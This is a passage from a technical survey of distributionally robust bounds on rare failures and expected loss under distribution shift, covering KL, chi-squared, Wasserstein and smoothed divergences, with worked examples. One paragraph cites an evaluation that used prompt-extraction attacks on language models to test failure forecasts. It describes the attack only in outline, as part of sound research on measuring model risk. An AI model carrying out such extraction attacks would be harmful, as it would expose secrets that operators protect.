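The proof is by construction. The test scores follow an exponential distribution, where a fraction e^(−s) of inputs score above s, so the one-in-N test score is log N. The deployment distribution is the same except for a fraction 2/N of inputs, whose scores follow the exponential shifted up by log N + D. These inputs all score above log N + D and make up more than 1/N of the total, so the one-in-N score in deployment is at least log N + D.

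It remains to check that the two distributions are close. Below log N + D, the likelihood ratio is 1 − 2/N. Above it, the shifted copy has N·e^D times the density of the original, and its weight of 2/N turns this into 2e^D, so the ratio is just under 1 + 2e^D. At most 3/N of the deployment inputs score that high, and the rest contribute a negative amount to the KL divergence, so

KL ≤ (3/N) · log(1 + 2e^D)

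The Wasserstein distance is at most 2(log N + D)/N, because a fraction 2/N of the probability moves up by log N + D. If D stays fixed and N grows, both the fraction and the distance go to zero.

When N = 1,000,000 and D = 5, one input in 148 million scores above 18.8 under the test distribution, while two in a million do in deployment. The failure is about 300 times as common in deployment, but the KL divergence is only 0.0000094 nats. On average, it would take about 730,000 deployment inputs for the scores to give odds of 1,000 to 1 that anything had changed. That is roughly how many it takes to see one or two inputs that score above 18.8, and until then the two distributions look the same.

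The result shows that no fixed KL or Wasserstein radius, however small, gives a guarantee that holds for every deployment size. Using chi-squared instead does not help. The likelihood ratio in the construction never exceeds 1 + 2e^D, so every f-divergence with a finite generator also goes to zero as N grows (chi-squared is about 4e^D/N, or 0.0006 in the example).

A guarantee is still possible when the deployment size N is known. For exponential test scores, the two-outcome equation with q = 1/N gives the exact maximum rise in the one-in-N score. This is about 1 + ρN in a KL ball of radius ρ, about log(ρN) in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, and log c under a ratio cap of c. With N at one million, a KL radius of 0.001 allows a rise of 1,001, the matched chi-squared radius of 0.002 allows 7.6, and a cap of 10 allows 2.3. To keep the rise below 5, the KL radius must be under about 4/N, which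 is four millionths of a nat at this N.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that their result does not apply to a sufficiently conservative forecast, and that it does not show that every estimator fails at a fixed deployment size. They also describe an assumption that controls the tail, which is that for high scores, the fraction of deployment inputs above any level is at most k times the fraction of test inputs above it. The one-in-N deployment score is then no higher than the one-in-kN test score. A ratio cap of k implies this assumption, which is why the cap's allowance does not grow with N.

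### Caution or pessimism

Rare failures do grow in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts with a password game in which each prompt is an attempt to extract a secret that a language model must not reveal. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same pool. *What's in a ball?* (2015) argues that tail errors are the main concern about model risk, for example in finance. A set in which a failure can become at most ten times as common would not protect against users who find and share a working attack.

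But these results show only that the tail deserves attention, not that a KL ball gives it the right amount, because nobody measured the KL divergence of those shifts. The two direct comparisons both suggest that a KL ball gives the tail far too much attention when the shift is ordinary drift.

The first comes from the new region in the speech example. For each divergence, take the smallest ball that contains the new region. Suppose the transcriber also has a serious failure with a measured rate of one in a million.

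| Smallest set that contains the new region | Worst-case rate of the serious failure |
|---|---|
| Ratio cap, 6 | 0.0006% |
| Chi-squared, 0.616 | 0.079% |
| KL, 0.165 | 1.9% |
| Squared Hellinger, 0.033 | 6.5% |
| Total variation, 0.18 | 18% |

If only the mix of recordings changes, the true rate in the new region is at most six in a million. The KL bound is about 3,000 times higher because it also covers a Q that barely changes the mix of recordings and uses the entire radius to make the one failure more likely.

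Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, make the second comparison, for control systems. They took 25 Gaussian distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they chose the reference Gaussian that allowed the smallest ball to contain all 25, then asked how low the failure rate under that reference must be to guarantee at most 1% throughout the ball. Under a ratio cap the answer was 0.49%, and under chi-squared 0.03%. Under KL, Hellinger and total variation it was zero, so a design that failed at all could not pass. (For KL the zero may be a matter of rounding. The two-outcome equation gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at their radius of 0.19, which makes no difference to an engineer.)

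The ratio cap does well here partly because Heinlein and colleagues could choose the reference. They chose one with a standard deviation of 2.03, wider than any of the 25, because the likelihood ratio between Gaussians of different widths is bounded only if the reference is the wider one. An engineer whose reference is a test set can't choose it this way. If the real data have a heavier tail than the test data, they fall outside the set for every finite cap, and the low worst case computed under the cap doesn't apply to them.

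For a single kind of failure, choosing a set amounts to choosing the largest multiple q/p it allows, and the engineer can judge directly whether that multiple is plausible. A KL radius of 0.1 allows a one-in-a-million failure to become 11,900 times as common. Such an increase is implausible from a change in accents or microphones, but plausible if people can trigger the failure on purpose, in which case its low rate in the test was never much evidence about its rate in use.

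## Unbounded losses and heavy tails

The transcriber's loss in the earlier examples was at most 10, so no shift could raise its expected loss above 10. Many losses have no upper bound. A wrong figure in a transcribed contract, for example, might cost nothing, a few pounds or several million. When the loss is unbounded, the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball can be infinite at every radius above zero.

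The standard example of a heavy-tailed loss is the Pareto distribution, in which a fraction x^(−a) of outcomes has a loss above x, for x ≥ 1. A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail. With a = 3, the expected loss is 1.5, one loss in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100.

### When the worst case is finite

The KL worst case is finite only if E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)], which appears in its dual, is finite for some λ > 0. This requires the probability of large losses to fall at least exponentially, so the worst case is infinite for Pareto losses with any exponent.

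For a power divergence of order α > 1, the corresponding formula raises the loss's excess over a threshold to the power α/(α − 1) and then takes the average. The worst-case expected loss is finite exactly when this average is finite. The chi-squared divergence has α = 2, so the loss must have finite variance.

| Set | What must be finite under P | Worst case for the Pareto loss with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
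| Ratio cap, 10 | average loss | 3.23 |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | average of ℓ² | 1.89 |
| Power of order 1.5, radius 0.1 | average of ℓ³ | infinite |
| KL, 0.1 | average of e^(ℓ/λ) for some λ | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger or total variation, any radius | the largest loss | infinite |

The last row is infinite because bounds on squared Hellinger and total variation allow even the rarest outcome to reach a fixed positive probability, as the previous section showed.

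The infinite value for KL is easy to construct by hand. Let R be a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1, whose mean is infinite. Its density is x^(−2) and the density of P is 3x^(−4), so their ratio is x²/3. The average of log x under R is 1, which gives

KL(R‖P) = 2 − log 3 = 0.90 nats

Let Q be a mixture of P with weight 1 − ε and R with weight ε. KL is convex, so KL(Q‖P) is at most 0.90ε. If ε is one in a million, Q is less than a millionth of a nat from P, but its mean is still infinite. The same construction works if P is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss is Gaussian. If that Gaussian is standard, KL(R‖P) is 0.92 nats. A chi-squared ball of any radius excludes both mixtures, because the average of L under R is infinite.

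Someone might reply that a distribution with an infinite mean is absurd and simply rule it out. This does not help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that around any heavy-tailed P there are distributions with a finite mean as large as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. (They call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential.) The proof picks a high level t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, since every loss involved exceeds t. The KL divergence is at most roughly

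(c/t) · log(1/P(loss above t))

For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence does not vanish and the radius limits c. For a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero.

With the Pareto loss and c = 100, the mean rises from 1.5 to about 151. The KL divergence required for this shift is 0.22 nats at t = 10,000, 0.0031 nats at t = 1 million, and 0.0000045 nats at t = 1 billion. If P is instead exponential with mean 1, the highest mean of any distribution within 0.1 nats of P is 1.52.

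### What the balls contain

*What's in a ball?* instead studies which tails the distributions in each ball can have. It writes the density of P as e^(−φ(x)) and classifies distributions by how fast φ grows.

| Tail of P | Growth of φ(x) | Examples | Heavier tails in a KL ball | Heavier tails in a power ball, α > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | linear or faster | Gaussian, exponential | many power laws, all with finite means | same type only |
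| Moderately heavy | between logarithmic and linear | lognormal, Weibull with shape below 1 | power laws, some with infinite means | same type only |
| Power law | logarithmic | Pareto | power laws, some with infinite means | power laws down to a limiting exponent |

(A Weibull distribution with shape k has a tail that falls like e^(−x^k), up to a scale factor.)

To derive the KL column, write the density of Q as e^(−ψ(x)). Then log L is φ − ψ, so KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[φ − ψ]. Unless Q is so irregular that E_Q[ψ] is infinite, the divergence is finite exactly when E_Q[φ] is. For an exponential P, φ is a multiple of x, so Q needs a finite mean. For a Gaussian P, φ is quadratic, so Q needs a finite second moment, and a power law with tail exponent 2.5 has one. For a lognormal P, φ grows only like the square of log x, so even distributions with infinite means can satisfy the condition.

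If P is light-tailed or moderately heavy-tailed, a power divergence is finite when the limit of ψ/φ far out in the tail is above (α − 1)/α and infinite when it is below. For chi-squared, this threshold is one half. If P is Gaussian, the chi-squared divergence is therefore finite for Gaussians with up to twice its variance, but infinite for any distribution with an exponential tail. If P is lognormal, it is finite for lognormals whose variance on the log scale is up to twice that of P.

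If P is a power law, the tail exponent of Q must exceed (α − 1)/α times that of P. A chi-squared ball around a Pareto loss with exponent 3 therefore admits only exponents above 1.5, so every distribution in it has a finite mean. Around a Pareto loss with exponent 1.8, the ball admits exponents just above 0.9, and the worst-case mean is infinite. This agrees with the condition from the dual, because a Pareto loss has finite variance only when its exponent exceeds 2.

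### Why a smaller radius does not help

*What's in a ball?* proves that a smaller radius cannot make an infinite bound finite, because a small ball contains the same kinds of tail as a large one. The result covers KL and every power divergence above order 1.

For any Q with a heavier tail than P and a finite divergence from it, we can build a new distribution that copies P up to a level M and has the shape of Q above M, scaled so that the total probability above M is the same as under P. Below M the likelihood ratio is 1 and contributes nothing to the divergence. Above M, once M is large enough, the scaling only lowers the likelihood ratio, so the contribution is no larger than the corresponding part of Q's divergence from P. That part shrinks to zero as M rises because the full divergence is a finite integral. For any divergence ball around P, a large enough M therefore puts the new distribution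 inside the ball, with a tail as heavy as Q's.

For the Pareto loss with a = 3, suppose a tail with exponent 1 replaces the original tail above M = 100. The divergence is 0.90 nats multiplied by the one-in-a-million probability of exceeding 100, which is 9 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The new distribution is identical to P up to 100, a range that contains 999,999 outcomes in a million, but its mean is infinite. A test set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no outcome above 100.

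This leaves lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull models without a suitable divergence. KL gives an infinite worst case. Power divergences give a finite one, but only by assuming that the true tail is not of a heavier type than the model's. That assumption is hard to defend because, as *What's in a ball?* points out, a limited sample is seldom enough to choose confidently between a lognormal, a Weibull and a power law. Taking α very close to 1 does not solve this. At α = 1.1, a ball around a lognormal includes lognormals whose logarithm has up to 11 times the variance, but still no power law.

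### Generators fitted to the tail

The remedy in *What's in a ball?* is to design the generator around P. The aim is a ball that contains, roughly, the distributions for which the average of ℓ^θ is finite, for some θ that the analyst chooses. Let Φ be a smooth, increasing stand-in for φ, such as (log x)²/(2σ²) for a lognormal whose logarithm has variance σ², and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The proposed generator is

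f(t) = t · [Φ⁻¹(log t)]^θ

If Q has a much heavier tail than P, then for large x the likelihood ratio behaves much like 1/p(x), whose logarithm is φ(x). Applying Φ⁻¹ to φ(x) gives roughly x. Each large outcome therefore contributes about x^θ times its density under Q, and the total is finite when the average of ℓ^θ under Q is finite.

This recipe gives KL when P is exponential and θ = 1, and a power divergence when P follows a power law. The new divergences lie between these two. For example, a lognormal P with σ² = ½ gives the generator f(t) = t · exp(θ√(log t)). When an outcome becomes a million times as common (t = 10⁶), f(t)/t is about 14 for KL, 260 for this generator with θ = 1.5, and a million for chi-squared.

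The formula is undefined for t below 1, so the generator uses t log t up to a joining point and the new formula beyond it, with constants chosen to make the value and slope match there. Small shifts therefore have almost the same divergence as under KL. Up to regularity conditions, the ball contains power laws with tail exponents above θ but not those with exponents below θ. For lognormal and Weibull models, the worst case is finite for every θ above 1.

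The worst-case distribution has a lighter tail than the heaviest-tailed distributions in the ball. For a lognormal P and θ = 1.5, its tail is of lognormal type, and the variance of the logarithm is 1.8 times the original. Similarly, a KL ball around a Gaussian contains distributions with power-law tails, but its worst case for the mean is another Gaussian.

*What's in a ball?* tries the method on solar particle events, which matter for the safety of spacecraft crews. The reference distribution is the worst 5% of a Weibull distribution with shape 0.40, taken from a published fit to one event, and its mean severity is 24.2. For each of several orders α, the calculation first finds the power ball whose worst case is 10% above that mean. It then finds the worst case in the smallest ball of the new kind that contains this worst-case distribution. The table gives the amount by which the second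 worst case exceeds the 10% margin, in percentage points.

| θ | α = 1.1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

*What's in a ball?* concludes that power divergences can substantially underestimate the risk. The numbers support this for α = 1.1, but from α = 1.5 upwards the difference is always less than two percentage points. The difference cannot be negative, because each new ball contains the distribution that produced the 10%. The table also shows that θ and the radius are hard to set together. A larger θ is meant to be stricter about tails, but in the first column it has a much larger margin because this calibration also enlarges the radius.

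*The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2019), the published version of this work, adds that no single f-divergence is appropriate for every reference model. The lognormal and Pareto cases suggest why. If the generator grows at least as fast as t^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, a ball around a lognormal contains no power laws. If it grows more slowly than every such power, a ball around a Pareto contains distributions with infinite means. The follow-up, *A toolkit for robust risk assessment using F-divergences* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2021), offers a family of generators that is easier to implement, with open-source software and applications in operations management, insurance and finance.

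The generator also has to fit what the analyst measures. Some analysts replace the average loss with the entropic risk measure, (1/b) · log E_Q[e^(bℓ)], which gives large losses more weight as b rises and in effect uses e^(bℓ) as the loss. If ℓ is Gaussian, e^(bℓ) is lognormal, so the worst-case entropic risk over a KL ball is infinite even though the worst-case average of ℓ is finite. A composite generator that uses t log t for moderate likelihood ratios and a faster-growing formula for large ones can keep both finite, provided that the faster-growing part suits the tail of e^(bℓ).

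Such a generator requires the analyst to specify the tail of P, even though the set built from it is meant to allow for error in that tail. An engineer with only a test set has no formula to start from when choosing φ.

### Power divergences and truncation

An analyst with a power-law reference P can use an ordinary power divergence of order α, which *What's in a ball?* credits to Glasserman and Xu (2014), who work on errors in financial risk models. Choosing α is difficult. The worst case is finite only if α/(α − 1) is below the tail exponent of P, so an exponent of 3 requires an α above 1.5, but the exponent is uncertain because estimating it depends on the rarest observations. The same α also determines how much heavier a tail the ball admits.

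Another way out is to truncate P, which means removing all outcomes above some level B. *What's in a ball?* attributes this to Watson and Holmes and to Schneider and Schweizer, in *Robust measurement of (heavy-tailed) risks*. Every worst case is then finite, but for KL its value depends heavily on B. For the Pareto loss with a = 3:

| Truncation level B | Fraction of P removed | KL worst case, radius 0.1 | Chi-squared worst case, radius 0.2 |
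|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 2.65 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 7.7 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 44.8 | 1.89 |

The expected loss under P is 1.50 in all three rows. Raising B from 100 to 10,000 changes P by one part in a million but multiplies the KL bound by 17, so the bound depends mostly on B, which no data can determine. *What's in a ball?* calls the level of truncation somewhat arbitrary and the truncated problem hard to solve numerically.

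A finite test set always has a largest loss, so it implicitly truncates P. Among a million Pareto losses with a = 3, the largest is typically around 100, and among a billion, around 1,000. The KL worst case calculated from such a sample is finite and looks unremarkable, but it rises without limit as the sample grows. An engineer can check for this by recalculating the bound on random halves and quarters of the test set. If the bound keeps rising with the sample size while the average loss stays about the same, the tail is probably too heavy for KL.

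Heavy tails cause this trouble only when the worst case lies in the direction of the tail. If we want to know how low the average of a non-negative reward ℓ could fall, the KL dual contains the average of e^(−ℓ/λ), which never exceeds 1. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2025) show that, among estimates of a heavy-tailed mean that must rarely be too high, one based on a KL worst case is the least conservative and compares favourably with truncation. Their result concerns sampling error, not a real change in the distribution, but it suggests that a heavy tail alone is not enough reason to dismiss KL.

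### Which losses have a ceiling

These difficulties do not arise when a loss has a known maximum that matters in practice, as with failure rates, scores on a fixed scale, and the squared error of a predicted probability. If the loss is unbounded, an engineer can still bound the probability that it exceeds some harmful level, since that probability is a failure rate, but this does not limit how large the loss is beyond that level.

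Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. Its tail is still light if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. With K possible answers, a calibrated model gives the correct answer a probability below u in at most a fraction K · u of cases. The log loss therefore exceeds x in at most a fraction K · e^(−x) of cases, and the KL worst case is finite. This bound is not guaranteed for an overconfident model, but its developer can cap the loss by mixing the uniform distribution into the output with a small weight. With 1,000 possible answers and a weight of 0.1%, every answer gets a probability of at least one in a million, so the log loss cannot exceed 13.8.

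Squared error on an unbounded quantity can have a heavier tail than the quantity itself, because squaring halves the tail exponent. Errors with tail exponent 3 have finite variance, but their squares have exponent 1.5 and therefore infinite variance, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite even over a chi-squared ball.

Monetary harm is the hardest case. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, but a limit that high has the same effect on a KL bound as truncation at 10,000. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about language models. A function that scores text of limited length has finitely many possible values, but they treat it as heavy-tailed in practice if the values are large enough and follow a heavy-tailed curve. They looked for such tails in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One open reward model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat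 model were roughly Gaussian, and a search for high-scoring texts found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of responses would have moved the chat model 13 nats from its original distribution and raised its average score by less than 0.03.

Clipping the loss at a fixed maximum always makes the bound finite, but the bound then applies to the clipped loss. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares, where returns are heavy-tailed and the extreme values represent real money. If its developers clip its rewards, the system has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

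## Shifts to inputs outside the test data

A factory photographs every part on its production line, and a classifier uses the photograph to decide whether the part is faulty. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and every test photograph contains at least one pixel at 0. Then a technician fits a new lamp that makes every pixel two levels brighter. The change is too small to notice by eye, but no new photograph contains a pixel at 0, so P and Q have no photograph in common.

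KL and chi-squared are infinite for this shift, and total variation and squared Hellinger are both 1, their maximum. All four values would be the same if the new photographs were of cats, because an f-divergence compares each photograph's probability under P with its probability under Q and does not account for whether a new photograph resembles an old one.

Sensor noise can make the old and new photographs overlap, but the divergence can still be very large. Suppose the scene never changes and each of 10,000 pixels has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels. If the lamp shifts every pixel by 2 levels, or half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125 nats per pixel and 1,250 nats in total. If the overall brightness had already varied during the test, with a standard deviation of 10 levels, the same shift would give only about 0.02 nats in total. An engineer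 who expects new lamps can therefore bring the new photographs inside a small KL ball by taking the test photographs under several lamps, but this works only for changes that someone has anticipated.

Total variation and squared Hellinger stay finite when Q contains new inputs, but they do not account for how extreme those inputs are. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) points out that the radius of a ball defined by either divergence limits only how much probability can move to new inputs. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the photographs to be replaced with any images, but it excludes the shift caused by the new lamp because the lamp slightly changes every photograph.

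The worst case over such a ball depends on inputs that nobody has tested. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) shows that the two-multiplier dual still holds when Q can put probability outside the support, with the extra condition that the highest possible loss minus η is at most λ times the limit of f(t)/t. For a failure rate the highest loss is 1, but for an unbounded loss no finite λ and η satisfy the condition.

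Gao and Kleywegt also show that a suitable radius can be impossible to set because KL divergence ignores how similar values are. They take a photograph that has lost contrast and compare its histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so every KL ball that contains the true image also contains the dark one. This is a single, hand-picked image, but KL divergence ignores the similarity between grey levels in any image.

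### When the test set is finite

The same problem arises even if nothing shifts. A test set of N photographs gives each of them probability 1/N, while a continuous distribution gives any particular photograph probability zero and so puts all its probability outside the test set. As Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, a continuous distribution is therefore at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from every finite test set. This includes the distribution that produced the test set. Liu and colleagues state more generally that an f-divergence ball around a finite sample contains either no continuous distribution or all of them.

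Reweighting a test set estimates the worst case in a ball around P, although the ball of reweighted test sets does not contain P. The estimate is usually good, but it cannot exceed the largest loss in the sample. If a classifier fails on one photograph in 10,000, a test of 1,000 photographs has a 90% chance of containing no failures, and every reweighting then gives a failure rate of zero.

### Measuring how far probability moves

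The Wasserstein distance includes the missing information about similarity. The analyst first chooses a distance d between inputs, here the average change in grey level per pixel. A transport plan pairs the probability in P with the probability in Q, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance that any plan achieves:

W(P, Q) = minimum over plans of: E[d(x, x′)]

For the new lamp, pairing each photograph with its brighter copy gives an average distance of 2 grey levels. No transport plan gives a smaller one, because the average brightness differs by 2. In Gao and Kleywegt's example, the true image is 30.7 levels away and the dark one 84.0, so a radius of 31 includes the true image and excludes the dark one.

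The comparison is very different when the mix of users changes. Suppose the factory's software also serves small workshops, whose photographs make up 5% of the test set but 15% of the photographs in use after a sales campaign. If the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' photographs is 60 levels, the change in mix moves a tenth of the probability by 60 levels, so the distance between the test set and the photographs in use is 6 levels.

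| Shift | KL | Total variation | Wasserstein, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every photograph two levels brighter | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| Workshops rise from 5% to 15% | 0.070 | 0.10 | 6 |
| One photograph in a million is of a new kind | infinite | 0.000001 | at most 0.0003 |

A KL ball of radius 0.1 contains the shift from the sales campaign but not the shift from the lamp, while a Wasserstein ball of radius 2 contains the lamp shift but not the campaign shift. Increasing the Wasserstein radius to 6 adds the campaign shift, but it also adds every distribution in which each photograph changes by 6 levels per pixel in the pattern that most harms the classifier.

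Gao and Kleywegt derive a dual for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball:

worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λρ + E_P[maximum over x′ of: ℓ(x′) − λ · d(x, x′)]

Here each test input keeps its weight but moves to the x′ with the best trade-off between higher loss and shorter distance, whereas the f-divergence dual reweights the inputs without moving them. With N test inputs, a worst-case distribution, if one exists, needs at most N + 1 points, because at most one input has to split its probability between two points.

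For a failure rate, the search is greedy and moves the inputs closest to a failure first. Suppose 10% of the test photographs are 5 levels from the nearest photograph that the classifier gets wrong, and the others are 40 levels from one. With a radius of 2, the worst case moves the close 10% first, which uses 0.5 of the radius, and then uses the remaining 1.5 to move another 3.75%. The failure rate rises to about 13.75%, even if the measured rate was one in a million. A Wasserstein ball therefore limits rare failures no more strictly than a total variation ball does, unless the failing inputs are far from ordinary ones.

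*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the worst case as a map that turns ordinary inputs into harmful ones. This has the advantage that an engineer could inspect the harmful inputs for plausibility.

The distance d also has to cover labels if the correct answers can change. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) adds a fixed amount κ to the distance between inputs when their labels differ. With κ = 20 in the factory example, relabelling a part would add as much distance as changing every pixel by 20 levels. The test data don't determine the right value of κ.

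### Losses or smoothness

Computing an f-divergence bound requires only the losses on the test inputs, plus the highest possible loss if Q can put probability outside the support. Computing a Wasserstein bound also requires knowing how the model behaves between the test inputs. If a numerical search fails to find the worst x′, the computed bound is too low and is no longer guaranteed to hold.

A Lipschitz constant K makes the search over x′ unnecessary. Moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most K, so the expected loss rises by at most Kρ within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. If the loss in the factory changes by at most 0.01 per grey level, the new lamp adds at most 0.02. The bound is sometimes exact. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) finds that the largest possible shift in the mean of a continuous outcome equals the radius,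 so simple arithmetic replaces the optimisation.

This shortcut often fails for large neural networks. Weber and colleagues cite a proof that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a common building block, and warn that the available bounds on it quickly become intractable or vacuous. A loss of 0 or 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant on continuous inputs, because it jumps at the decision boundary. Weber and colleagues' own Hellinger bound uses the mean, variance and maximum of the loss, and works for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But it gives no useful guarantee for the new lamp, because the Hellinger distance there is 1.

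### Kernel distance and Lévy-Prokhorov sets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among functions that are sufficiently smooth as defined by the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of width 20 grey levels, the new lamp gives an MMD of at most 0.10, out of a maximum of 1.41. But MMD soon stops growing with distance, so two single photographs have an MMD of 1.41 whether they are 60 or 200 levels apart. An MMD ball gives a simple bound only when the loss belongs to the kernel's family of functions, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

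The Lévy-Prokhorov distance is at most ε if a transport plan moves at least 1 − ε of the probability by a distance of at most ε. Because ε limits both a distance and a probability, its meaning depends on the units of distance. If 1 stands for the full range from black to white, the distribution under the new lamp is at most 2/255 ≈ 0.008 from P. Separate limits are easier to interpret. For example, 99% of photographs may change by at most 2 levels and the other 1% may change arbitrarily. If no input may exceed the distance limit, the set of allowed distributions becomes a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, which *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses to widen conformal guarantees.

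### Moving and reweighting together

The new lamp and the sales campaign could happen in the same month. A Wasserstein ball might then need a radius of up to 8, most of it for the campaign, and no finite KL radius would do. Liu and colleagues combine the two distances in a smoothed f-divergence. A distribution Q belongs to their set if some intermediate distribution R satisfies both of these limits:

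W(P, R) ≤ ε and divergence between R and Q ≤ r

In the example, R consists of the brighter photographs in the old mix. A movement limit of 2 levels and a KL(Q‖R) limit of 0.070 nats are enough to include both changes.

The order of the KL matters here. Liu and colleagues mainly use KL(R‖Q), which suits sampling error. That order lets a share 1 − e^(−r) of the probability go to any input, however strange, or about 7% at a radius of 0.070. Their computational results cover f-divergences in general, so an engineer who wants to keep Q near the test photographs can use KL(Q‖R) instead. The dual combines the two earlier ones:

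minimum over λ, γ ≥ 0 and η of: η + λr + γε + E_P[maximum over x′ of: λ f*((ℓ(x′) − η)/λ) − γ · d(x, x′)]

The condition on the highest loss still applies when f(t)/t has a finite limit. Liu and colleagues say this problem is not much harder computationally than its two components if one can efficiently find the highest loss within a given distance of each test input. Finding that loss is the difficult part for a large neural network.

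For sampling error, smoothing repairs a real defect. Liu and colleagues construct continuous losses for which the unsmoothed KL bound is certain to be too low for at least one of the available decisions. With any positive ε, the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the sample size N. For Lévy-Prokhorov smoothing it is at most

(8/ε)^C · e^(−rN)

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the input space. For one feature between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.1, C is 10 and about 480 observations bring the bound below 1%. For ten such features, C is at least 4 × 10¹², and the formula asks for more than 10¹⁴ observations. Plain Wasserstein balls have a similar problem. The distance between a sample and its continuous source shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions can take about a thousand times as much data.

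Another method adds Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them, which makes the KL divergence for the new lamp finite but not necessarily small. With independent noise of 20 levels on each of 10,000 pixels, the divergence can still reach 50 nats, because the small shifts add up across pixels.

Other combinations change the transport plan. Sinkhorn sets add an entropy term that spreads each test input over nearby inputs, so the calculation can average over random neighbours instead of searching for the worst one. According to *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026), these sets are meant to make computation easier and uncertainty more realistic. Unbalanced optimal transport lets a plan create or remove some probability, with a penalty, so it can reweight a group instead of moving it. The same paper notes that an earlier robust method used unbalanced transport to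 handle outliers in training data, which is a different problem from a shift after deployment.

### Robustness against conservatism

A larger Wasserstein ball covers more shifts but can make decisions worse. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much more loss a robustly trained model has in use than the best possible model for Q. One term in the bound is K times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball, and it falls to zero once the ball contains Q. Another is a penalty that grows with the radius. The remaining terms do not depend on the radius.

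This bound describes the trade-off but does not prove that robust training helps. In Li and colleagues' one-variable example, for a shift of size s, the bound is s under ordinary training and the larger of s and the radius under robust training. Both methods give the same decision at every radius below 1.

The newsvendor problem of how much stock to order behaves similarly. The loss has the same maximum slope for every order quantity, so an unrestricted Wasserstein ball adds the same amount to each order's worst case and the best order doesn't change. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only Gaussian demand with a shifted mean in their simulations. When they knew the size of the shift but not its direction, robust orders tended to do better relative to ordinary ones as the shift grew, though not in every direction. In a second problem, with ten stores, setting the radius well above the true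 shift made the robust method buy far too much stock when early orders were cheap, which made it substantially more expensive than ordinary optimisation.

*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 study of where to run experiments, also found that its robust Wasserstein method did better than the alternatives whenever there was a shift, but worse than a rival method when there was none. The simulation used the correct value of the method's shift parameter, which a real user would have to guess.

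Some gains from robust training may have little to do with the shift. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), robust training lowered the squared error on perturbed test sets by about 10% when the probability of a shift was zero, and by about 11% when it was 25%. Because the improvement is nearly as large without a shift, it looks more like the effect of ordinary regularisation, which prevents a model from fitting noise.

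Excessive caution is clearest in the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes. Raising each of those outcomes by ρ/β moves the distribution a Wasserstein distance of exactly ρ, so the worst case in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ adds ρ/β to that average. For an exponential loss with mean 1 and a radius of 0.01, the average over the worst one in a thousand rises from 7.9 to 17.9, and the average over the worst one in a million rises from 14.8 to about 10,015. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that this inflation is most severe for light tails. Chi-squared and similar divergences also inflate the tail, though for light tails the lower bound Deo proves is only a constant factor. Deo's alternative excludes distributions with heavier tails than the reference, so it is less conservative but relies on a correct estimate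 of the tail.

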